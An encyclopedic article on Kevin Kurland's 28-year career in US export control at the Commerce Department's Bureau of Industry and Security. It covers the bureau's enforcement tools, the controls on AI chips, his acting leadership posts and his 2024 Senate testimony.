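# Kevin Kurland's career in export enforcement at the US Commerce Department

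## The Bureau of Industry and Security and its enforcement posts

Kevin J. Kurland worked for 28 years at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology. He held the agency's two most senior career posts, one of them in enforcement, according to *Kevin Kurland*, a biography from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

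BIS regulates exports of dual-use items, which are products, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that shapes parts for passenger jets can also shape missile parts, and a military laboratory can use the same chips that train a commercial language model. The bureau writes the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the items that need a government license for export to particular countries, and its own staff investigate shipments made without a required license. In *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, Kurland (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that no other federal agency, and no other country, had as broad a set of tools for enforcing export rules. He was testifying for the bureau, so this is not an independent assessment.

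An under secretary runs BIS. The U.S. Code provides for two assistant secretaries below that post, and most of the bureau is divided between them. Export Administration writes the rules and decides on license applications. If the departments reviewing an application cannot agree, the case goes up to an Operating Committee within Export Administration. Export Enforcement investigates and penalizes violations. The two sides' work overlaps. Enforcement staff advise on license applications. Under the Commerce Department order *Bureau of Industry and Security* (2017), which lays out the agency's offices, the assistant secretary for enforcement also recommends ways to make the regulations clearer and easier to enforce.

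### Three names that are easy to confuse

Export Enforcement handles all enforcement for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The special agents work in one of its offices, the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE). According to the bureau's *BIS leadership and offices*, they are sworn federal officers who can make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas and seize goods that are about to leave the country illegally.

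The Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA) also belongs to Export Enforcement, but its staff are analysts. They examine license applications to judge whether the foreign buyer is suitable, request visits to buyers abroad, and supply the agents with research drawn from databases and intelligence. (Export Enforcement has one more office, which polices American participation in unsanctioned foreign boycotts.)

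As far as the published record shows, Kurland never headed the Office of Export Enforcement (OEE), the agents' office, whose name is easily confused with Export Enforcement, the entire enforcement side. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement leadership* has him directing OEA, the analysts' office, from 2011 to 2021 and then sharing in the leadership of Export Enforcement, above both agents and analysts. That page lists no post inside OEE, and neither does the Bureau's *Kevin J. Kurland* or *Kevin Kurland* from Beacon Global Strategies, the consultancy he joined after leaving government. All three omit the years between 1997 and 2002, so they don't rule out a junior job there at the start of his career.

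Other people ran OEE in the years when Kurland was senior enough to do so. FreightWaves' *BIS pockmarked by vacancies*, an undated article from 2018 or later, reports that Douglas Hassebrock led OEE while Kurland managed OEA. John Sonderman was OEE's director by December 2020, according to an archived Bureau of Industry and Security page, and was still signing orders under that title in March 2023 and September 2024 (Federal Register, 2023; Federal Register, 2024). He has since moved up to principal deputy assistant secretary for Export Enforcement, a post Kurland had held.

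### The ranks, and who can hold them

The Commerce Department's *DOO 10-16* (2022) states that the president appoints the assistant secretaries on both sides of BIS with the Senate's consent. An assistant secretary is normally a political appointee who leaves with the administration. A career civil servant can usually expect to fill the post only temporarily, while it has no confirmed holder.

The deputy assistant secretary ranks next and takes over the assistant secretary's duties during an absence or vacancy. The 2017 order described this person as the "principal deputy", and the phrase later became part of the title. Kurland testified in April 2024 as deputy assistant secretary. One BIS biography gives Kurland's title as principal deputy assistant secretary but describes the job in almost the same words as the other biography, so in Export Enforcement only the title seems to have changed.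 The word "principal" is more useful in Export Administration, which has several deputies. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Names Officials Heading Reorganized Export Administration Division* (2024) reported the arrival of the first deputy assistant secretary for strategic trade, and there is now another for technology security.

Whether a political appointee can serve as deputy depends on how the agency has classified the post. These deputies belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service. *Position Descriptions*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), divides the service's posts into "General" ones, which career or political appointees may hold, and "Career Reserved" ones, which are limited to career employees because the public must be able to trust the holder's impartiality. OPM gives law enforcement as an example of Career Reserved work. The 2024 Plum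 Book, a directory of federal posts open to political appointment (GPO 2024), lists the deputy for Export Administration but no deputy for Export Enforcement. This absence suggests that the enforcement post was reserved for career staff, but does not confirm it.

"Acting" has a precise legal meaning in the title of a Senate-confirmed post. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026) explains that when such a post falls vacant, its "first assistant" automatically becomes the acting officer by default. The president may instead choose certain senior officials of the agency or someone the Senate has already confirmed for another job. Career officials can therefore serve. An acting officer generally has the full authority of the office, but for a limited period. Kurland signed orders as acting assistant secretary in February 2025. The statute does not cover posts below that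 level, so "acting" before a deputy's title means only that the person was filling in.

The longer phrase, "performing the non-exclusive functions and duties of", describes delegation. Exclusive duties are those that a statute or regulation reserves for one officer. An agency can delegate the rest to someone else, who then does much of the assistant secretary's work without being the acting assistant secretary. Some courts have accepted that the time limits do not apply to non-exclusive duties, but others have struck down delegations of an office's entire workload as a way around the law. This route is also open to both career and political officials. P. Lee Smith held this status at BIS, and a BIS biography called Smith the "senior appointed enforcement official". Even BIS did not always use the labels consistently, and its December 2020 list has Smith performing the assistant secretary's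 duties and, on the next line, Kurland as acting assistant secretary for the same post.

### The tools

A license permits a particular export to a particular buyer. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item and the destination, and sometimes on who will use the item and for what. BIS announces in advance how it will treat certain applications. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial," while the outcome of a "case-by-case" review depends on the facts of the application.

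In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is genuine and whether it uses the goods as declared. The visit can come before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. It is the main direct test for diversion, the rerouting of goods to a forbidden user or country, but it requires the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government does not allow a check within 60 days of the request, BIS may put the unchecked company on the Unverified List and, after another 60 days, on the Entity List.

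The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Exporters may still deal with them, but must keep extra records and cannot use license exceptions, which let some goods be exported without an individual license. The much harsher Entity List requires a license for sales to a listed party, which in practice cuts that party off from many American goods. An interagency committee identifies the parties to list, and Kurland told the senators that the overwhelming majority of nominations came from Export Enforcement's analysts.

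A temporary denial order bars named people and companies from taking any part in exports under the regulations for up to 180 days, and BIS can seek to renew it. Nobody else may ship controlled goods to those parties or service what they already have. The assistant secretary for Export Enforcement signs the order if BIS shows that a violation is "imminent". Under the test in the Federal Register (2025), a violation can be imminent because it is close in time or because it is likely, and BIS need not know when it will happen. Kurland applied that test in February 2025 to a network that had allegedly sent a mass spectrometer from California to Moscow through Türkiye, using false invoices and paperwork that named a buyer in Uzbekistan.

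Export violations can lead to criminal or administrative penalties. In a criminal case, BIS agents investigate, the Justice Department prosecutes, and a court can send the defendant to prison. In an administrative case, BIS itself imposes a fine, a loss of export privileges, or both. It can also suspend the loss of privileges for a company that has settled, while keeping the option to impose it later, as it did with the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. After a criminal conviction, BIS may also deny the offender's export privileges for ten years and revoke existing licenses, as it did in an order in the Federal Register (2024).

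### One invented shipment

Suppose in December 2026 a server dealer in California gets an order for 400 AI servers from a data-center company in Malaysia. The dealer checks the buyer against the Entity List and the Unverified List and finds no match. But the servers contain advanced chips, the buyer has no American parent, and BIS has just begun to require a license for Malaysia and four other countries, so the dealer applies for one.

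Export Administration receives the application, and OEA's analysts research the buyer. The company is eight months old and has never run a data center, so the analysts ask for a site check before anyone decides. An officer visits the site and finds a finished hall, a power connection and a manager who gives plausible answers. The analysts withdraw their doubts, the other departments agree, and BIS issues the license.

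The servers arrive in spring. In summer OEA asks for a second visit to count them, but no date can be arranged. After sixty days BIS puts the company on the Unverified List, and after another sixty the company goes on the Entity List. By then OEE's agents have subpoenaed the freight forwarder's emails, which show that most of the servers went on to Shenzhen under invoices for office equipment, and that the dealer's sales manager knew. The agents detain another shipment, bound for a sister company, at the port of Los Angeles and ask for a temporary denial order against the buyer, the forwarder and the manager. The assistant secretary signs the order because the detained shipment indicates that a repeat violation is likely.

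The Justice Department charges the manager, who pleads guilty and goes to prison. BIS then denies the manager export privileges for ten years. The dealer settles with BIS for a fine and a suspended denial order. If the firm had found the emails itself and reported them, it could have asked for a smaller penalty.

By contrast, none of the steps taken after the 400 servers arrived recovered any chips. Each step either punished someone or stopped the next shipment. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes a similar complaint about BIS-approved sales to China, saying that the bureau has "almost zero leverage" over what buyers do with the chips once they arrive. The system therefore depends heavily on the license and the first check, and on the analysts who handle both.

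### Dates of the chip controls

In October 2022, BIS began to require licenses to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. In October 2023 it changed the performance limits to catch chips that manufacturers had designed to fall just below the old ones, and applied the controls to more countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, extended the license requirement to the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, which BIS never enforced. On January 13, 2026, shortly after Kurland's departure, BIS began to review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial. It also capped these exports, and IAPS puts the cap at half the number of the same model sold for use in the United States. The Bureau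 of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere, even outside China, that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to get a license.

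## Kurland's posts from 1997 to 2026

Kurland worked in Export Administration, the licensing side of BIS, from 2002 to 2011, then moved to enforcement. He returned to Export Administration in 2025, his last year at the bureau.

Most of the dates below come from biographies that BIS and Kurland's later employers published. These share so much wording that they probably derive from one text, so their agreement is weak evidence that the dates are right. Staff lists and signed orders are a better check on the senior posts. They also show that Kurland twice served as acting assistant secretary, the top job in enforcement, which none of the biographies mentions.

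| Dates | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1997 | International trade analyst | Graham & James |
| 1997–2002 | Not publicly known | BIS |
| 2002–2006 | Director, Treaty Compliance Division | Export Administration |
| 2006–2011 | Director, Office of Technology Evaluation | Export Administration |
| 2009–2011 | Acting chief of staff | Export Administration |
| 2009–2017 | Member, Task Force on Export Control Reform | White House, alongside BIS posts |
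| 2011–2021 | Director, Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA) | Export Enforcement |
| 2019–2021 | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Office of the under secretary |
| 2020 or 2021 to 2025 | Deputy assistant secretary, later "principal deputy" | Export Enforcement |
| 2021 (by May, until at least mid-November) | Acting assistant secretary | Export Enforcement |
| Early 2025 | Acting assistant secretary | Export Enforcement |
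| 2025 | Acting principal deputy assistant secretary for strategic trade and technology security | Export Administration |
| From January 2026 | Senior adviser | Beacon Global Strategies |
| 2026 | Senior technical expert (non-resident) | CSIS |

### Treaties and technology, 1997–2011

Kurland has a bachelor's degree in international relations from Syracuse University and a master's in comparative regional studies, specializing in Europe, from American University. Before BIS he was a trade analyst at the law firm Graham & James. The 1997 start date fits two other sources. Axelrod (2022), then the assistant secretary for enforcement, began a conference speech in June 2022 by thanking "Kevin" for 25 years of work at the bureau, and CSIS gives a total of 28 years.

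Kurland's first post on record, from 2002, is director of the Treaty Compliance Division, which handles American companies' duties under arms control treaties, above all the Chemical Weapons Convention. Plants that make or use certain chemicals must declare them, and international inspectors may come to check. The division collects the declarations and sends staff to accompany the inspectors.

In 2006 Kurland took over the Office of Technology Evaluation. The Bureau of Industry and Security now says the office analyzes whether export controls are effective, identifies new technologies that may need them, and checks "foreign availability", meaning whether buyers could get the same item from another country. If they could, a control may cost American firms sales without keeping the item from anyone. The office's duties may have been somewhat different in Kurland's time.

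From 2009, Kurland was acting chief of staff to the assistant secretary for Export Administration while keeping his post in the technology office.

### The export control reform task force

Kurland was a member of the White House Task Force on Export Control Reform, an interagency group, from 2009 to 2017. President Obama wanted to overhaul a system that had developed piecemeal. The State Department licensed weapons from one list and BIS licensed dual-use goods from another, so a company whose product might fall on either list first had to find out which agency to ask. Several agencies also investigated export violations and could end up pursuing the same suspect.

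In *Spotlight on Commerce*, a blog post for a Commerce Department series about its staff, Kurland listed the four goals that Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2010. The government was to have one control list, one licensing agency, one information technology platform, and one agency primarily responsible for coordinating enforcement.

Kurland wrote that he played an "integral role" in this work but did not specify which parts of the plan he had worked on. He attributed his seat on the task force to his two Export Administration jobs, which had exposed him to security and economic issues across the department. The series was meant to promote the president's program, so doubts about the plan were unlikely to appear in it.

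The reform fell well short of the four goals. State and Commerce still keep separate lists and issue separate licenses. The government moved many less sensitive military items, such as ordinary parts for military aircraft, from the State Department's list to BIS's, and BIS has controlled some purely military goods ever since. It also set up an Export Enforcement Coordination Center in the Department of Homeland Security. Kurland told senators in 2024 that the center keeps more than 20 federal agencies from interfering with each other's cases, and that BIS fills one of its deputy director positions.

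### Ten years with the analysts

Kurland still held both Export Administration jobs when he wrote the blog post, in about July 2011. That date is based on his statement that agencies had been working on the four goals for 15 months. If the year in the biographies is right, he moved to enforcement as director of OEA, the analysts' office, in the second half of 2011.

He kept that post for about ten years, longer than any other. OEA is responsible for requesting end-use checks, such as one that BIS carried out in Malaysia in March 2019. The check turned up evidence of about ten unlicensed shipments to Iran through that country, including helicopter shafts and transmitters. BIS cited the findings that June when it again renewed the temporary denial order that had barred the Iranian airline Mahan Airways from receiving American goods since 2008. This history appears in the Bureau of Industry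 and Security's *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2021), a later renewal that Kurland signed.

In 2019 Kurland became deputy chief of staff for policy to the under secretary who heads BIS. According to the biographies, he also directed OEA until 2021, so he appears to have held both jobs for about two years. The biographies don't cover how he divided his work between them or what the policy job involved.

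### Acting assistant secretary in 2021

A Bureau of Industry and Security staff list from about December 2020 confirms the policy job. It also contains the contradiction mentioned earlier, since it lists P. Lee Smith as "performing" the duties of the assistant secretary for enforcement and Kurland, on the next line, as acting assistant secretary.

Signed orders are better evidence than a web page here. Each temporary denial order bears the title of the official who signed it with the assistant secretary's authority. The Mahan order came up for renewal about every six months, so it records who had that authority at three points within a year:

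- On November 24, 2020, Smith (2020), in *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, granted the renewal as the official performing the assistant secretary's duties.
- On May 21, 2021, Kurland signed as acting assistant secretary.
- On November 17, 2021, Kurland signed the next Bureau of Industry and Security renewal under the same title.

Smith was therefore doing the job only weeks before the list. The list names a deputy assistant secretary for Export Administration, Matthew Borman, but no deputy for Export Enforcement, and Kurland's name appears where that deputy's should be. BIS most likely left the word "deputy" out of Kurland's title. If so, he was acting deputy assistant secretary at the end of 2020, with Smith above him.

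This would also resolve a second conflict. BIS gives 2021 as the last year of Kurland's earlier posts, which suggests that he became deputy then. But Beacon's announcement, reprinted in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Beacon Global Strategies Launches New Export Control Practice* (2026), dates his time as deputy from 2020. Both dates could be right if Kurland began as acting deputy in 2020 and gave up his earlier posts in 2021. No document confirms this, and the list may instead contain some other mistake.

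Based on the orders, the first acting period began between November 24, 2020 and May 21, 2021. It most likely began in January 2021, when the administration changed, because Smith was a political appointee and under the Vacancies Act the deputy becomes acting head by default. The period ended when Matthew Axelrod, whom the Senate confirmed in December 2021, took over as assistant secretary.

The orders also show some of what the acting job involved. The agents' office, OEE, asked for the May renewal in writing on April 27. Its evidence included public flight-tracking data, which showed Mahan flying aircraft covered by American controls between Iran and Shanghai, Dubai and Guangzhou. Kurland reviewed the record, found the violations "significant, deliberate and covert", and extended the ban for 180 days. In November the new evidence included flights to Istanbul and Shenzhen and an aircraft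 under maintenance at a Tehran airport. BIS had renewed the order more than two dozen times before Kurland signed it, and the May and November findings have the same wording. The orders therefore reveal little about his own views, though they are good evidence of his authority.

### From "deputy" to "principal deputy"

Kurland was Axelrod's deputy. Kurland's written statement to the Senate, dated January 23, 2024, gives his title as deputy assistant secretary, and in it he called himself "the senior career official in Export Enforcement". A Bureau of Industry and Security staff list from about April 2024 also names him as deputy. Borman, his counterpart in Export Administration, was already "principal deputy" on that list, so the bureau was not yet using the longer title for both posts.

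A later Bureau of Industry and Security biography lists Kurland as "principal deputy". His title therefore probably changed after the spring of 2024, although the dates on which archives stored these pages are only a rough guide. Beacon's announcement applies the title to the whole period from 2020 to 2025, a normal shortcut in a biography, but Kurland was not using it for most of those years.

The organization below him had grown. Smith's Bureau of Industry and Security biography lists more than 130 agents in 23 places in the United States and seven abroad. Kurland's later biography lists agents and analysts in 30 American locations and ten embassies and consulates. Some of the increase may be because the later biography includes analysts as well as agents.

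### Two acting posts in 2025

The Biden administration's appointees left in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that they included Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for Export Administration. Kurland again filled in as head of enforcement, and on February 6 he signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2025) as acting assistant secretary. The order was against the network that had allegedly sent a mass spectrometer to Moscow. OEE had investigated eight exports or attempted exports by the network, worth a total of about $1.2 million.

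Kurland's second acting period had ended by September 30, 2025, when a "senior advisor" performing the assistant secretary's duties signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges* concerning the Russian carrier Ural Airlines.

In 2025 Kurland moved to Export Administration, the side that writes the rules, as acting principal deputy assistant secretary for strategic trade and technology security. This was the top career job there. According to Beacon's biography, the job involved overseeing policy on export controls and on the defense industrial base, the companies and supplies that the military depends on. CSIS says it also covered Section 232 and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. Section 232 is the law under which the Commerce Department investigates whether imports threaten national security, and presidents have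 used it to impose tariffs. The committee is an interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

Borman had held the same post before Kurland. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Matthew S. Borman* gives him an identical title and much the same duties, including export controls and Section 232 investigations. Reuters' *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say* used the older title, principal deputy for export administration, and called Borman the most senior career official in export administration. So Kurland filled the vacancy Borman left, but only temporarily. None of the biographies gives the month Kurland started, so someone else may have covered the job in between.

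Borman's experience was harder to replace. He had helped carry out the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips under both Trump and Biden, and helped bring more than 30 countries into similar controls on Russia. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, called him "the heart of BIS". Kurland knew rule-writing from his work before 2011 and on the reform task force, but had since worked mostly in enforcement. He also had less support than Borman had. Eileen Albanese, the longtime director of the office that licenses semiconductors and other security-controlled items, had left around the same time as Borman.

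Timura and Toussaint (2026) report in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that license applications took longer to process that year than at any time in more than 30 years. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule after trade talks with China. The biographies list drafting rules and processing licenses among Kurland's responsibilities, but there is no public evidence that he took part in these decisions.

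BIS has since filled the post. Katherine Reid now holds it, and the title is once again principal deputy assistant secretary for Export Administration.

### The departures from BIS

Kurland left in December 2025. Reuters reported this in one sentence of a story about another official's exit, and Air Freight News carried the story in January 2026. Reuters, Beacon and CSIS give no reason for Kurland's departure.

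Reuters reported other departures in the same story. It said the administration had pushed Borman out in the spring of 2025, and Borman later joined the law firm Akin Gump. Three people told Reuters that Albanese had also left, and two of them said she had been forced out. Dan Clutch, a former acting director of OEE, started at the machinery maker Caterpillar in August, and Reuters did not suggest that he had been pressured to leave. Elizabeth Cannon resigned in January 2026 from the office that had barred nearly all Chinese cars from the American market. Two sources told Reuters that the department would otherwise have reassigned her.

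One of the administration's own appointees also left. James Rockas became deputy under secretary in January 2025 and moved to the State Department in April, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Project 2025 Contributor No Longer With BIS as Deputy Undersecretary* (2025).

BIS has only about 500 staff, so losing a handful of people with decades of experience matters. Timura and Toussaint write that senior career officials have "departed or been encouraged to leave", taking expertise and institutional memory with them. They also see an opening for exporters, because new officials may be less attached to existing rules. Both are lawyers at Gibson Dunn who were advising exporters on how to take advantage of the situation, so they had a reason to look for such an opening. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more worried. He argued to Reuters,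 in comments about Cannon, that the government needs people who can think through the risks even during a détente with China.

Enforcement seems to have suffered less than licensing. Timura and Toussaint call the administration's commitment to enforcement "an island of continuity", but they also note a sharp drop in new Entity List designations.

### The 2021 award and the work after government

In December 2021, the month of Axelrod's confirmation, Kurland received the Presidential Rank Award of Meritorious Executive. The president gives this award only to career members of the Senior Executive Service, for sustained accomplishment, and no more than 5 percent of them can receive it in a year. The biographies all list the award but give no specific reason for it.

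Beacon announced on January 13, 2026, that Kurland had joined as a senior adviser, about a month after he left BIS. The firm was opening a practice in export controls and industrial strategy under Meghan Harris, who had worked on both at BIS, on the National Security Council staff and in the semiconductor industry. Kurland said in the announcement that companies need advisers who can help them "anticipate regulatory shifts".

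Kurland is a non-resident senior technical expert with the Economics Program and the Scholl Chair in International Business at CSIS. CSIS gives no start date, but its biography of him was probably written in 2026, since it describes him as a Beacon adviser. He still held the role on November 18, when CSIS published his analysis *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026).

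## Kurland's public profile during the controls on AI chips

Kurland spent most of his career out of public view. The public record of him before 2021 is mostly staff lists and the 2011 blog post on export control reform. There is more from his years as deputy, but almost all his recorded comments on AI chips while in government come from one Senate hearing, on April 10, 2024. He was speaking for the Commerce Department, so his answers are best read as an official's account of his own agency's work.

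No newspaper or magazine seems to have published a profile of Kurland. Reporters mentioned him briefly, usually because of the office he held or his departure. The Commerce Department also published little about him. Its *Kevin J. Kurland, Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement* is a web page with his title and an empty heading for related content.

Kurland was also a conference speaker. ACAMS, an association for specialists in financial crime, has a speaker biography of him that mentions his award, so it dates from December 2021 or later. The text is almost identical to the bureau's biography and does not include anything he said.

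Matthew Axelrod, the assistant secretary, was the main public face of enforcement from 2022 to 2024. He gave the speeches, issued the October 2022 policy on end-use checks, and testified to a House subcommittee in December 2023. *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (Axelrod, 2023) opens with sentences that Kurland's Senate statements repeat almost word for word. Kurland's statements describe the mission as keeping the country's "most sensitive technologies out of the world's most dangerous hands", as does a speech by Axelrod that BIS published about three years after Axelrod took office. Kurland's prepared text is therefore good evidence of the department's message but weak evidence of his own views, for which his unscripted answers to senators are more useful.

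### The postponed hearing of January 2024

The Senate subcommittee on emerging threats and spending oversight first planned its hearing for January 23, 2024. *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024) lists three witnesses: Eun Young Choi of the Justice Department, Kurland, and James Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), which also investigates export crimes.

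The subcommittee postponed the session because its top Republican, Mitt Romney, was "under the weather", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Kurland's written statement was already public, and the newsletter quoted it, highlighting the end-use checks in China and a planned enforcement network with Japan and South Korea.

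Kurland submitted a revised statement in April, and most of the changes are updates. He counted 14 locations for the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in January and 17 in April. The later version also adds new criminal cases, including the indictment of a Google engineer. In January he wrote that BIS had completed over 130 checks in China "in the year since" the October 2022 policy. In April he gave the same figure, "over 130", for the whole time since the policy, about 18 months. Either BIS had done few checks in the extra months or nobody had updated the count.

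### The strategy and its figures

The hearing took place on April 10 and lasted about an hour and a half. The same three witnesses testified, all under oath. That week Romney and the chair, Maggie Hassan, had introduced the Export Controls Enforcement Improvement Act, according to *Senator Hassan Leads Hearing on Strengthening National Security Through Export Control Enforcement*, from Hassan's office.

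Kurland presented a strategy in which Export Enforcement would concentrate on the most pressing threats, work more closely with companies and other governments, and punish violations aggressively. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' transcript *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025) puts the staff for this work at about 200 agents and analysts.

To show that BIS was concentrating on the right targets, Kurland reported that it had done over 1,500 end-use checks in more than 60 countries in 2023, its highest annual total. The checks led BIS to add 63 parties to the Unverified List, including 31 in China that were added because the checks had not been scheduled in time. He also wrote that Chinese, Russian and Iranian parties made up about 80 percent of the year's additions to the Entity List.

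The main example of partnership was the Strike Force, which Commerce and Justice lead with three other investigative agencies. Local teams of agents and prosecutors work on cases using leads from analysts in Washington. Choi told the senators that the teams had charged 16 cases since May 2023 and obtained guilty pleas from four defendants. She counted 15 local teams, not 17. Kurland cited the same 16 cases as "a significant amount of success".

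The cases vary widely. In one, prosecutors alleged that two Russians and a Brooklyn resident had supplied companies tied to the Russian military, including one in the supply chain for drones. In the Google case, they accused Linwei Ding of moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. Stopping the theft of information takes different methods from stopping chip shipments, so the total of 16 is not a measure of how well the Strike Force was doing against chip smuggling.

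For the third part, punishment, Kurland relied heavily on the Seagate case, which he raised in his opening remarks and with three senators. In April 2023 BIS fined the company $300 million for shipping millions of hard disk drives to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei without a license. Huawei was on the Entity List, and a special rule extended the license requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology. When the rule took effect, the other two major makers of hard disk drives publicly stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued and became Huawei's only supplier of the drives. The settlement also included a suspended five-year ban on exporting.

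The Seagate penalty was the first under the Huawei rule and the largest that BIS had ever imposed without a parallel criminal case. The violation was fairly easy to notice, since Seagate's two competitors had announced that they were stopping sales to Huawei. Smugglers who use shell companies and false invoices are much harder to find.

Most of Kurland's numbers measure the agency's activity (checks, listings, convictions and fines). Several senators wanted to know how many controlled goods reached forbidden buyers, but none of the numbers measure that.

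### Romney on AI chips

Romney asked the panel how much was getting past the controls, and whether the country was "a sieve" or merely dripping. Nobody offered an estimate, but Mancuso replied that legitimate trade far outweighed illicit trade.

He then asked Kurland whether the government could actually limit the supply of AI chips. He argued that AI software is hard to control and that some of it is already freely available, so some people think limiting chips is the only way to prevent the worst uses of AI.

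Kurland did not answer Romney's question with a yes or no. He called it "a complex problem set" and explained two of the difficulties. Most chips are made outside the United States, which makes violators harder to identify. And in many partner countries, licensing officials have little contact with enforcement officials, so the enforcers don't know what has been licensed and the licensing staff don't know what is leaving without a license. He said the biggest vulnerability was exports for which no one had applied for a license. His answer was informative and more candid than the prepared statement.

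He also said that BIS had announced that morning that it was adding six Chinese companies to the Entity List, four of them over AI chips for China's military. His descriptions of the four varied during the afternoon. He told Rick Scott that they were involved in "providing" AI chips to military modernization programs, and told Romney that they were "explicitly diverting" them. When Hassan asked for details, he said the companies were being listed for "seeking to acquire" the chips. The difference is important because delivering chips, unlike trying to buy them, would mean that the controls had already failed. Hassan asked how egregious the violations were, and Kurland answered with a general account of China's methods and the need for more staff overseas. She remarked that the subcommittee might learn more the next day.

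Kurland answered more directly when Romney asked about penalties for companies that ship such chips to China. He said they could face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine in a criminal case, or an administrative fine of about $365,000 or twice the value of the violation. These maximums matter most to people and companies that American authorities can reach. The Entity List is often the only practical sanction against a trading company in China.

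Later Romney proposed that companies selling highly sensitive items to countries outside the allied coalition be required to track and report where each item went, or pay heavy fines. Choi passed this to Kurland, who said, "I cannot respond to policy prescriptions. I am on the enforcement side." Kurland promised to enforce any new rule aggressively and asked for more analysts, agents and attachés. Mancuso then said that his agency did not make policy either. Romney had asked all three what they would change if they were king for a day, and none of them said whether the tracking idea would work.

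Career officials normally avoid endorsing a policy that the administration has not adopted. But Kurland could have said whether such records would help an investigator, which is a question about enforcement.

### Scott on licenses, Lankford on Huawei

Scott, a Florida Republican, argued that BIS approved far too much trade with China. He said that in 2022 it denied only 7 percent of license applications for China, approved 3,249 and returned 980 without action. If the 7 percent refers to all applications, there were about 4,550, and BIS approved roughly 71 percent of them. Scott asked whether that was a comfortable rate and whether the government should presume denial for China.

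Kurland began by saying he was "on the export enforcement side of the house", not the side "that does the licensing", and then listed enforcement actions. When Scott pressed him, he explained that the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Defense review every application anew, with added intelligence. He attributed the high number of approvals to the high volume of trade. He did not say whether the approval rate was right or whether he favored a presumption of denial.

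The two sides are separate, but less completely than this answer suggested. Kurland's written statement says that Export Enforcement's tools include supplying the derogatory information that can lead to a license denial. He had spent ten years running the office whose analysts do that work. He could have described how often they advised against a sale to China, and how often the other agencies agreed, without discussing policy.

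Scott also asked whether the government should ban TikTok. Kurland left the question to Choi. BIS's enforcement staff had no evident role in the matter.

James Lankford of Oklahoma wanted a way to measure success against Huawei, which he said had become a $100 billion company. Kurland noted that the company had been on the Entity List since 2019. "But they are still getting bigger," Lankford said. Kurland replied that the list was "not necessarily aimed at preventing their growth" but at keeping Huawei from misusing American technology.

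That is a fair point about the law, since a company can lose its American suppliers and still grow by selling phones at home or buying parts elsewhere, which makes its revenue a poor test of the controls. But Kurland did not give Lankford the measure he had asked for. He said only that officials had "a level of confidence" that the restrictions had had a significant impact. Asked which Chinese company might be the next Huawei, he named none and said that BIS reviewed intelligence daily.

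Kurland did much better when Lankford asked how quickly companies learn of additions to the Entity List. He said that BIS works with customs officers to identify shipments the next day, and that the government offers a free combined list of restricted parties, which companies can load into their own software. The list was most useful to small firms that could not afford a commercial screening service.

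### Blumenthal on American chips in Russian weapons

In the sharpest exchange, which was about Russia, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired a separate investigations subcommittee, said President Zelensky had handed him a folder of evidence on American components in Russian weapons. "This system is not working," he said. His staff had found that exports by the American chipmakers Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices to five countries near Russia rose steeply between 2021 and 2022. Exports to Kazakhstan grew by more than 1,000 percent.

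A senator asked Kurland whether he was aware that American technology was flowing through these countries into weapons that killed Ukrainians. He replied, "That is correct, Senator."

Kurland was less direct about what the government was doing to stop it. He said most of the shipments came from places outside the 39-country coalition, such as China and the United Arab Emirates. Blumenthal pointed out that neither was among the five countries Kurland had named, and that two of the five, Finland and Turkey, belonged to NATO. Kurland didn't discuss those two again.

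Blumenthal then asked whether the manufacturers must know that something was wrong. Kurland would not say they must, but he agreed that industry needed to do more. He said he had personally signed more than 40 letters to major distributors, manufacturers and express carriers over the previous few months. Blumenthal interrupted before Kurland could finish describing them. The letters probably named suspicious buyers, since Kurland later talked about giving companies lists and asking them to stop selling "voluntarily".

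Such a letter can work faster than the Entity List because it does not need an interagency vote, and a company that ignores one will find it harder to plead ignorance later. But the letter Kurland described was a request. Blumenthal told him that "talk is cheap" and asked for something stronger than "jawboning" but short of criminal prosecution. Kurland said BIS had been tightening its controls, then added that this was "on the other side of the bureau". He again did not mention tools that his own side of the bureau had, including the administrative fines he had just described to Romney.

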